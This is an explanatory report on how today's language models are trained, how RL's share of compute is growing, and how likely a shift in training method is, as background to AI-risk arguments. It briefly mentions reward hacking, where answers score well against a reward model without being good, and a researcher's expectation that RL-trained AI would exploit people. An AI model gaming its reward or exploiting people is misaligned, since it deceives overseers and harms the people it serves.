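# Will transformative AI be trained like today's large language models, and what follows for arguments about AI risk

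## How today's models are trained, and what would count as a different method

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. It does not exist yet, and how developers will train it is an open question. Much of the current debate about its dangers nonetheless starts from large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. These are neural networks that learn to predict text from an enormous body of human writing, and that developers then tune to be useful. What researchers observe in today's models is evidence about the first transformative AI if developers train it the same way. If they use a different method, much of that evidence, whether reassuring or alarming, may not apply.

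Two people can agree about every existing language model and still disagree about the danger of AI, because they expect different things of the way future AI will be trained. Suppose both accept that developers can get helpful and honest behaviour out of today's models without much trouble. Someone who expects more of the same method will count that as good news. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, takes little comfort from it. In *Foom & Doom 2* he attributes the good behaviour to imitative learning, which means learning to act by reproducing what people wrote or did. He expects future AI to get its behaviour from reinforcement learning (RL) instead, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward score. He thinks such an AI would treat people as one more mechanism to exploit.

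### The current pipeline

The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they train them. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes nearly everything, so its Olmo 3 models are a convenient guide. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage of training. The models are well behind the frontier and small, at 7 and 32 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, also called weights). Their figures therefore show how training is structured but give little indication of its present scale.

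Pretraining comes first. The network reads a very large body of data and learns to predict each next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a text with tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ the training procedure adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. After "The Eiffel Tower stands in", a network that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. Truth and helpfulness don't appear in the formula. Only the match with the text does.

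The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 went through 5.5 trillion tokens this way. Two shorter stages with the same loss followed, each of 100 billion tokens: "midtraining" on mathematics, code and question-answering, then an extension to long documents. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data, to prepare the ground for later stages, so even the so-called base model has already seen some of what post-training will teach. (Post-training is the collective name for everything after pretraining.)

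A base model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute built from the same base model by post-training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

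Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, is the first part of that work. It keeps the next-token loss but changes the data to prompts paired with good responses, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes. The model still learns by imitation, though not always by imitating people. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, for example, includes synthetic examples with long chains of reasoning.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of answers to train a model. Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which people pick the better of two answers, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. In the usual version, the reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where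 $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead means about an 88% chance. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert points out that instruction tuning trains the model to reproduce a given response token by token, while RLHF grades the response as a whole and also shows the model what to avoid. However, the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and training the language model hard enough against it produces answers that score well without being good.

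Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers and needs no reward model. For its reasoning variant, the answers come from other models rather than people. A 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family wrote the chosen ones, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the rejected ones. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter development model simply to imitate the chosen answers, its average score across ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Training on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. They guess that the model had already seen better answers than the ones it was copying, but that it could still learn from the difference between a good answer and a bad one.

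The newest stage takes its reward from an automatic check. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR): a mathematics answer matches the key or it doesn't, a program passes its tests or it doesn't. The standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

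Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an answer that the model itself has written, and $r$ is the reward, say 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an earlier version of it, normally the one that entered this stage. The KL term measures how much the two differ. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the new model gives an answer and the probability the old model gives it. $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this difference.

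Suppose the earlier model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts. The policy that maximises $J$ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, so its success rate is about 45% when $\beta = 0.5$. Weakening the penalty to $\beta = 0.1$ raises the rate above 99.9%.

Under the update rule set out in *Sparsity Curse* (2026), the model samples answers, and training raises the probability of each in proportion to its reward. An answer the model never produces earns no reward, so at the outset RLVR can only reinforce answers that earlier training has made likely enough to be sampled. Problems that are too easy are also of little use, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's developers discarded prompts the model already solved too often to learn from. The update rule determines which answers become more likely, but it does not specify what goal, if any, the trained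 model ends up with.

Some recent work drops the KL penalty, which keeps the model being trained close to the earlier model. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), describes the penalty as standard in most RLVR systems of its time, but *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows more recent work in setting its coefficient, $\beta$, to zero. The model then still starts from its imitative training, but nothing in the objective keeps it close to that starting point.

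The order and content of the training stages vary between models. Among the open models compared in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through instruction tuning, then DPO, then RLVR, while Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model, had its reinforcement learning before DPO and a further alignment stage at the end. Olmo 3's RL stage mixes automatic checks with general chat prompts, where another language model judges the responses. The later stages matter a great deal for some abilities. On the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct scored 8.2% after instruction tuning, 23.3% after DPO and 57.9% after RLVR.

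Ettinger and colleagues needed 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips to produce their first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Pretraining and its two follow-up stages took about 47 of those days. They estimated the total cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour.

The finished model can also use computation to think at run time. Olmo 3 Think writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and during RL its outputs averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Many systems also have tools, such as a code interpreter, and retrieval, which fetches documents and adds them to the text the model reads. Run-time reasoning, tools and retrieval don't change the weights. Developers freeze these before release, so each conversation starts from the same weights. The model can use what it worked out in an earlier conversation only if somebody saved it as text and includes that text in its input.

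### Evolution or replacement

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop after artificial general intelligence (AGI), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe much the same pipeline and call it the current paradigm. They use AGI to mean a system at roughly the level of the median person on a very broad set of cognitive tasks, a lower bar than the more usual one of matching humans across nearly all cognitive work. They say there is fairly broad agreement that the present pipeline won't reach even that level without additions, though they cite no survey for it.

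Genewein and colleagues sort possible changes into two groups. Evolutions of the paradigm include much longer working memory, training models to make decisions in interactive environments, and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after deployment and retains what it learns. Paradigm shifts are more drastic changes, such as completely new architectures or optimisation procedures, pretraining with RL instead of text prediction, explicit models of the world, and brain-like "spiking" hardware. They regard some evolutions as necessary for AGI and think shifts are nearly impossible to predict.

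The distinction is useful, but the line between the groups is unclear. Part of the test for an evolution is that a large research community is already working on it with frontier-scale models, which depends more on researchers than on the method. World models appear in both groups. New architectures in effect do too, since the discussion of evolutions includes Mamba and S4, two designs without the transformer's attention mechanism (the part that lets each token draw on all earlier ones). For judging arguments about risk, it is more useful to ask what has changed in the training, and by how much. A scale of four degrees is enough for this.

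| Degree of change | Example | Base learned from human data? | Weights fixed after release? | Trained neural network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same stages, other proportions | Olmo 3.1 Think | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Added parts, such as lasting memory or continual learning | A language model that keeps updating its weights on the job | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Neural network on another base | AlphaZero | No | Yes | Yes |
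| 4. Something other than a trained neural network | Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI | No | No, it learns as it acts | No |

The only substantive difference between Olmo 3.1 Think and Olmo 3 Think is a longer run of RL. The score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Olmo 3.1 Think is still "trained like a language model", and that would remain true if RL came to use most of the computation. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year mid- and post-training have begun to match and overtake pretraining in the amount of computation they use.

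Now imagine a language model that its owner sets to work in an office and that updates its weights every night from the day's tasks. The phrase still describes how the model began. After six months it no longer describes the thing in the office, whose weights nobody tested before release. (If the same model merely kept a diary and read it back each morning, its weights would stay as they were, and the gap between the tested model and the working one would be smaller.)

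AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go, is a neural network trained by gradient descent, like Claude. But it started from random weights and the rules of the game, and learned by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. Arguments that depend on a model being trained on human text therefore don't apply to AlphaZero, though arguments about neural networks in general still do.

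AIXI, included here as the far end of the scale, is a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, favours the simple ones, and plans for the most reward. Nobody can compute it exactly. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published a working approximation that learned a few small games by statistical prediction and random search, without a neural network. Genewein and colleagues judge such algorithms impractical so far.

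In this report, degrees 1 and 2 are extensions of the pipeline, because pretraining on human data remains the base, and degrees 3 and 4 are paradigm shifts. Some cases are harder to classify. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 RL-Zero sounds like reinforcement learning from scratch, but it belongs at degree 1 because "zero" only means that RL starts directly from the pretrained base model, without instruction tuning. A Mamba model that went through the same stages on the same text would also belong at degree 1, because its base would still come from human writing despite the different architecture. Byrnes's "brain-like AGI", his name for a future AI that learns by model-based RL without imitative pretraining, belongs at degree 3 or 4, depending on how far one accepts his view in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that the brain's algorithm is a fundamentally different type of learner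 from a deep neural network.

### Where the question comes from

Early writing on AI risk mostly didn't face this problem because it wasn't about any particular training method. A typical example is a talk on why alignment is hard, *AI Alignment*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of safe AI. *AI Alignment* reasons from utility functions. An agent with inconsistent preferences about a pair of gambles will pay a penny to throw a switch before a coin lands and another penny to throw it back afterwards. An agent that avoids all such losses behaves as if it had a utility function. If this argument is right, it applies to any agent, however it was produced. Taylor (2016) and her co-authors came closer to practice with eight research areas for advanced machine-learning systems, but they asked for solutions that would still work on systems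 far more capable than any that existed then.

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who went on to lead early work on RLHF, made the narrower proposal that researchers concentrate on "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI that people build without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He thought the chance of it was above 10%, because the previous thirty years had shown how far learning algorithms could get with enough data and computation. His case for making it a research priority didn't rest on that probability alone.

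Work could begin at once, because the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on architecture or choice of optimiser. He also argued that knowing these details in advance could speed up the work by a factor of at most one over the probability of the most likely option. For example, if the most likely design has a one-in-four chance, knowing the true design would make the work at most four times faster than assuming the most likely one. He expected much of the work to be useful even if AGI turned out not to be prosaic, since it would probably still share techniques with prosaic AGI. He also thought prosaic AGI deserved more attention because it is more likely if AGI comes soon, and he guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times more if AI arrives within fifteen years than if it arrives later.

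Some MIRI researchers objected that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that safety would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that nobody had an argument strong enough for such confidence, since that means ruling out every solution anyone might find. He added that if they were right, it was worth establishing this early, because the world would then have to rely on coordination between developers. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he expected prosaic AI to be easier to align than MIRI did.

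In 2016, two years before OpenAI's first GPT model, "prosaic" meant something different from what "trained like a language model" means now. Christiano thought that a superhuman prosaic AGI would most likely come from reinforcement learning, because he expected that extending other methods past human performance would take new ideas. His example was a system that learns to play games, which is degree 3 on the scale above.

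## What has changed and what has lasted in frontier training, 2018 to 2026

When Christiano guessed in 2016 that reinforcement learning would produce superhuman AI, AlphaGo had just beaten one of the world's best Go players. Text prediction soon turned out to be the more productive route. In June 2018 OpenAI trained its first GPT, a network of 117 million parameters, to predict the text of about 7,000 unpublished books, and then tuned it separately for each task. GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text. It could do many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without tuning. Developers have since changed much of the training around the prediction stage, but every large model whose training they have documented still includes that stage.

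### What developers added

Pretraining has changed mostly in scale. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes detailed accounts of its models, trained the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That is about 110 times GPT-3's total. Like GPT-3, V4 is a transformer that learns to predict the next token. Its loss has one small added term, for an extra module that predicts the token after next. For most of training, that module's errors count at 0.3 of the normal weight.

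RLHF reached large models in early 2022, when Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published InstructGPT. Human raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Pretraining stayed the same, since OpenAI made InstructGPT by tuning finished GPT-3 models.

Human feedback has lasted less well. When DeepSeek trained V4, it dropped the separate reward model that classic RLHF uses for tasks that no automatic check can grade. V4 instead grades answers itself against written rubrics, and RL trains it to grade and answer together. DeepSeek reports that this takes only a small set of human annotations.

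Mixture-of-experts layers reduced the computation that large networks need, without changing the training objective. Each such layer contains many small sub-networks, called "experts", and a router sends each token through only a few of them. In V4's larger model, a layer has 384 of these experts, six of which process any given token, plus one that processes every token. As a result, only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, about 3%, are active at a time.

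RLVR became prominent with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a working recipe with its R1 model in January 2025. The early tasks were mostly self-contained problems with checkable answers. During 2025 developers moved to interactive environments, where a model runs commands, searches or edits files, sees the results and continues. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an RL stage in which the model acted in both real and synthetic environments. By the end of the year, DeepSeek had over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, many of them synthetic, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

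Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* shows how a developer can create such tasks. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer models on top of a base model from Moonshot. An agent deletes one feature from a working program that has a large set of tests, leaving the rest of the program functional. Composer then has to restore the feature, and the tests determine its reward. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for this version as for the previous one.

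Synthetic text is now used in the earlier stages of training too. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to pretrain Motif 3 came from Nvidia's Nemotron collection. *Motif 3* (2026) lists a dataset made for instruction tuning among the parts of the collection used. DeepSeek, however, filters mass-produced machine text out of its web data over concern that it would degrade the model.

Late in the pipeline, models now learn from other models. DeepSeek trains a specialist model for each field by supervised fine-tuning and then RL. A single final model then writes its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards those the specialists would have given. Developers call this on-policy distillation, and in DeepSeek's V4 it entirely replaced the last, mixed stage of RL. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar step. The final model is again learning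 by imitation, this time from networks already trained with RL.

The most recent open releases follow this outline, though the order of the stages is less fixed than it used to be. In November, *K2-Horizon* (2026) described six models of 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, trained by pretraining, mid-training, RL and distillation. The smallest model went straight from mid-training into alternating rounds of RL on mathematics and code, because RL on mathematics alone had made its answers too uniform. An experiment from October, *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), merges the stages into one procedure, but its pretraining stream has only 20 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of V4's.

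### How much of the compute goes to reinforcement learning

Few developers disclose how much compute they use for post-training relative to pretraining, and those who do count different things. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports the highest disclosed ratio, with post-training using more compute than the base model's pretraining. Cursor ran RL 20 times further than for its previous model, which had the same base. The post gives no absolute amounts. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run Grok 4's RL at the scale of pretraining, but it gave no figures either.

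| Model | Disclosed compute | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175B (2022) | 1.6% of pretraining | RL |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | About 5% of pretraining | RL and some data generation |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Over 10% of pretraining | All post-training |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 17% of the total | RL, with offline data generation left out of the total |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | Over 100% of pretraining | All post-training of a specialised coding model |

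The Olmo figure comes from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, which puts RL at about 1.4 million GPU-hours and predicts that RL's share will rise as models reason longer and use more tools.

Genewein and colleagues say that mid- and post-training have begun to match and overtake general pretraining. Apart from Cursor's, the figures in the table are well below that level. The two can still be compatible. Genewein and colleagues give no numbers and may know of unpublished ones from Google DeepMind. They also include mid-training, much of which is ordinary text prediction on selected data. K2-Horizon's smallest model, for instance, went through about 0.6 trillion tokens of mid-training after 5 trillion of pretraining. Their statement could therefore be true of a model that spends much less than half its compute on RL. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry newsletter, Kourabi and Patel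 (2026) also describe the laboratories as intent on scaling RL. This supports the direction of the trend, but they don't give RL's share of compute.

RL's share of training depends partly on whether it is measured in chip-hours or in arithmetic performed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, assumes in its cost estimates that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20% in RL, where much of the time is spent generating answers. At the midpoints of these ranges, a developer that uses 17% of its chip-hours for RL does about 9% of its arithmetic in RL.

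More importantly, a unit of compute teaches the model much less in RL than in pretraining. DeepSeek's algorithm samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R)$$

Training makes answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so the passes get +0.75 and the failures −0.25. If all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards, even though the attempts used just as much compute. Even in a useful group, a pass or fail gives at most one bit of information about an answer that may run to 10,000 tokens, whereas pretraining provides a correct answer for every token.

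That may be part of why RL tends to leave most of a network's weights almost unchanged. Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) compared ten language models before and after RL and found that it had noticeably changed only 5 to 30% of the weights. Those runs were small by 2026 standards, so the fraction may be higher in models like Composer.

Small changes to the weights can still transform behaviour. InstructGPT's RL stage used 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining and turned a model that merely continued text into one people preferred to use. By contrast, DeepSeek trained an existing model on almost a trillion more tokens to give V3.2 a form of attention that needs less compute, and the result scored about the same on benchmarks and in human comparisons, as DeepSeek intended. RL's share of compute is also hard to compare across years. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost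 burden* argues that RL has probably become considerably more efficient since o1, so a 10% share in 2026 may produce more learning than the same share did in 2024, though it calls the data on RL scaling thin.

Despite this growth, RL still depends on a good base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied how best to split a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, because RL became worthwhile once the base model was good enough to learn from. In the larger models tested, more RL did little to raise the chance of getting at least one right answer in sixteen tries, and more pretraining could raise it further. These models are tiny, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to frontier models. But Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, reports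 that a lower pretraining loss also led to better RL results at a scale of about a trillion parameters.

Developers are also spending more on larger base models again, after holding back for a while. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a September 2025 analysis of why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot's researchers complained that RL and run-time computation had grown quickly while most open models stayed at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot responded with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Cursor, the company with the highest disclosed ratio of post-training to pretraining, is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute.

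### New architectures in large models

Most of the architectural change has been to attention. In the original transformer, attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. This became a serious problem once models began to produce tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning.

The mildest way to reduce the computation and memory that attention needs is to have each token attend to less of the earlier text. In MiMo-V2-Flash, five of every six attention layers attend only to the last 128 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a small scoring network to pick out the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens. DeepSeek-V4 adds compression. Some of its layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and attend to a selection of the entries, while others merge every 128 tokens and attend to all the entries. With a context of a million tokens, V4's larger model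 needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for earlier tokens.

Linear attention departs further from the original design. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that each linear attention head in Kimi K3 keeps a table of 16,384 running sums and adds every new token into it, without storing the tokens separately. The millionth token therefore takes no more work than the tenth. After 128 tokens, however, the stored items start to overlap, and the head can no longer retrieve a single item cleanly. Moonshot therefore combines linear and full attention. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, three of every four attention layers are linear, and the others keep full attention.

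Moonshot introduced this mechanism in a 48-billion-parameter test model in October 2025. By July 2026, it was offering a flagship Kimi model almost 60 times as large that used a modified version. Nine months is a short time for a new core component to go from a test model to a frontier model. The change is still degree 1 on the previous section's scale, though, because the training data and objectives are of the same kind as before.

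Diffusion language models would change the training objective. They start from masked or noisy text and refine many tokens at once, instead of generating text from left to right. Google DeepMind showed an experimental one in May 2025, and the start-up Inception Labs sells another. In latent reasoning, a model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly instead of writing out its reasoning. By 2025, researchers had built models of a few billion parameters that work this way. None of the large open models described here uses either method. Wide use of latent reasoning would matter for safety even if the training data stayed the same, because people could no longer read the model's reasoning.

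### The capability trend

The pipeline, with these additions, was still producing better models in September 2026. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. The best score on the index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is a little over 9 points a year up to o1 and about 14 a year since. The faster rise since o1 counts against the argument, made in 2024, that the method had reached its limit.

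This doesn't mean the method will suffice for transformative AI. No score on the index corresponds to transformative AI, so we can't use it to measure how far away models are. Benchmarks also favour tasks with gradable answers, which RLVR trains models on directly. A model could keep gaining points while lacking an ability the tests barely measure, such as learning a job over several months.

The inputs behind the trend may not keep growing either. Genewein and colleagues say that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, and they cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade. Developers also sustained the trend by adding RLVR and environments, so it is stronger evidence about a pipeline that keeps being extended than about any fixed version of it.

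### AI systems that work on AI

Methods may change faster now that AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the second estimate. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, said it now had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities.

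If these figures are even roughly right, laboratories can try many more ideas than they could a year ago, including ideas that would replace the pipeline. But Genewein and colleagues point out that automated researchers must still run experiments and wait for results, and that the experiments keep getting larger. They also attribute most past efficiency gains to many small improvements that add up, with few breakthroughs as large as the transformer. Current systems do best where success is easy to measure, which is more often true of tuning an existing method than of inventing a new one. In the short run, automation could therefore entrench the pipeline by improving it faster than any rival.

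### What closed laboratories leave unknown

Nearly all the detail above comes from developers who release their models' weights. Outsiders don't know what share of compute OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend on RL, how much of their pretraining text came from other models, or whether the objective still keeps the trained model close to its base. The best evidence on these companies is indirect, such as Epoch AI's guide to RL environments, which draws on interviews with 18 people at start-ups and frontier laboratories.

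DeepSeek estimates that its open model V4 trails the best closed models in reasoning by three to six months. If documented methods get that close, the closed laboratories probably don't owe their lead to a radically different method. This evidence is weaker if open developers train on text that closed models wrote, because their models could then inherit abilities without the developers knowing how those abilities arose. The estimate is also based on a comparison with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it would not reflect a change of method in any closed model since then.

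## How often AI methods have been replaced, and what that rate predicts

Since 2018 developers have kept adding to one training method. That alone gives little indication of when another might replace it. One way to estimate this is to look at how often AI researchers have switched methods before and assume they will keep switching at a similar rate.

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI risk, made an estimate of this kind in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He was answering people who say that language models can never become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm and is too far away to worry about. Alexander thinks the conclusion doesn't follow even if language models are a dead end.

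His landmarks are neural networks (1950s), multi-layer perceptrons (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer and the large language model (2017), RLHF and chatbots (2022), and reasoning at run time (2024). He forecasts from these dates using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted $a$ years has an even chance of lasting another $a$.

The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose the transformer will go unmatched for $T$ years in total, and today is equally likely to fall anywhere in that period. Then the fraction already past, $a/T$, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The next shift comes within $t$ years if $T \le a+t$, which is the same as $a/T \ge a/(a+t)$. So

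$$P(\text{shift within } t \text{ years}) = 1 - \frac{a}{a+t} = \frac{t}{a+t}$$

The transformer is nine years old, so the formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For deep learning, which is sixteen years old, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a shift that large should give it a 25% chance of coming in the next three to five years. People who expect language models to suffice think AGI will arrive about that soon. The formula also gives a one-in-ten chance that nothing as important as the transformer turns up for another 81 years.

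### The choice of starting date

The answer moves a lot with the landmark that starts the count.

| Last shift | Age in 2026 | Another within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at run time (2024) | 2 | 60% | 71% | 83% |
| RLHF and chatbots (2022) | 4 | 43% | 56% | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 36% | 53% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 24% | 38% |

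These are forecasts of different events. A change as large as the one in 2024 would extend the pipeline again, as developers have done every year or two, while one as large as the shift to deep learning might mean giving up trained neural networks altogether.

The transformer row is harder to interpret. Before 2017 the usual language model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Replacing an LSTM with a transformer trained on the same text with the same loss is only degree 1 on the scale in the opening section. Alexander's 2017 entry combines that replacement with the rise of models pretrained on general text. Another architecture as good as the transformer could well arrive by 2029 and still learn from human writing, so 25% is not an estimate of how likely developers are to abandon human data.

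A separate count could start in 2018, when OpenAI's first GPT was pretrained on books, and would give a 27% chance of replacement within three years, based solely on the method's age. Board games provide the clearest precedent for dropping human data. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before it beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and by the end of 2017 AlphaZero had learned to play without them. However, the rules of a game determine exactly who won, and most work has no such perfect test of success.

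Alexander's list also reflects what people remember. It has nothing between 1967 and 2010, although backpropagation, which still trains every large network, became popular in 1986 and the LSTM dates from 1997. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, divides the recent past differently, into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

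In 2019, when the transformer was two years old, the rule would have given a 78% chance of an equally large shift by 2026. None has come, unless reasoning counts. The rule left a 22% chance of no such shift, so this one case doesn't refute it, but the case shows how high the rule's estimates are when the last landmark is recent.

Alexander thinks the next shift will come sooner than Lindy's law predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI systems will soon add to it. Suppose shifts depend on accumulated research effort rather than time, and effort grows by 22% a year (an invented figure). The next three years would then contain about as much effort as the last nine, and the chance of a shift in those three years would rise from 25% to 50%. The increase could be smaller, because later ideas may be harder to find and most of the new researchers work on improving the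 existing pipeline.

A new method also takes time to go from invention to use. Neural networks took about half a century. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which laboratories have now done. Kimi's linear attention went from a test model to a flagship in nine months, which supports his view for parts that fit into the existing pipeline. A different learning procedure could reuse the chips but perhaps not the data or the years of tuning. With a two-year lag, the chance of having an advance as large as the transformer in use within five years falls from 36% to 25%. With a five-year lag, it falls to zero unless somebody has already invented the method.

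### Few large changes or many small ones

How much a new method could add is a separate question, and the best evidence on it is about efficiency. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (90% interval: 2 to 22 months). Forecasters often interpret this as a steady stream of inventions.

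Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions behind a gain in compute efficiency of about 22,000-fold. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the newer components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTM to transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

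Most of the missing gain turned out to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. To reach a modest level of performance an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. This happens when the two improve at different rates. Say the part of the loss that training can remove falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ for an LSTM trained with compute $C$, and as $bC^{-\beta}$ for a transformer, with $\beta$ larger than $\alpha$. Setting the two losses equal gives the factor by which the LSTM needs more compute than a transformer trained with $C$:

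$$G(C) = k\, C^{\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

where $k$ is a constant. If $\beta$ were 20% larger than $\alpha$ (again an invented figure), every hundredfold increase in compute would make the transformer's advantage 2.5 times as large, without anybody inventing anything.

The measured trends, extended to the compute budgets of 2023, give a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data, accounts for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. Because these factors multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms, which make up 72%, 16% and 12% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is "punctuated", with rare changes of architecture between long periods of refinement.

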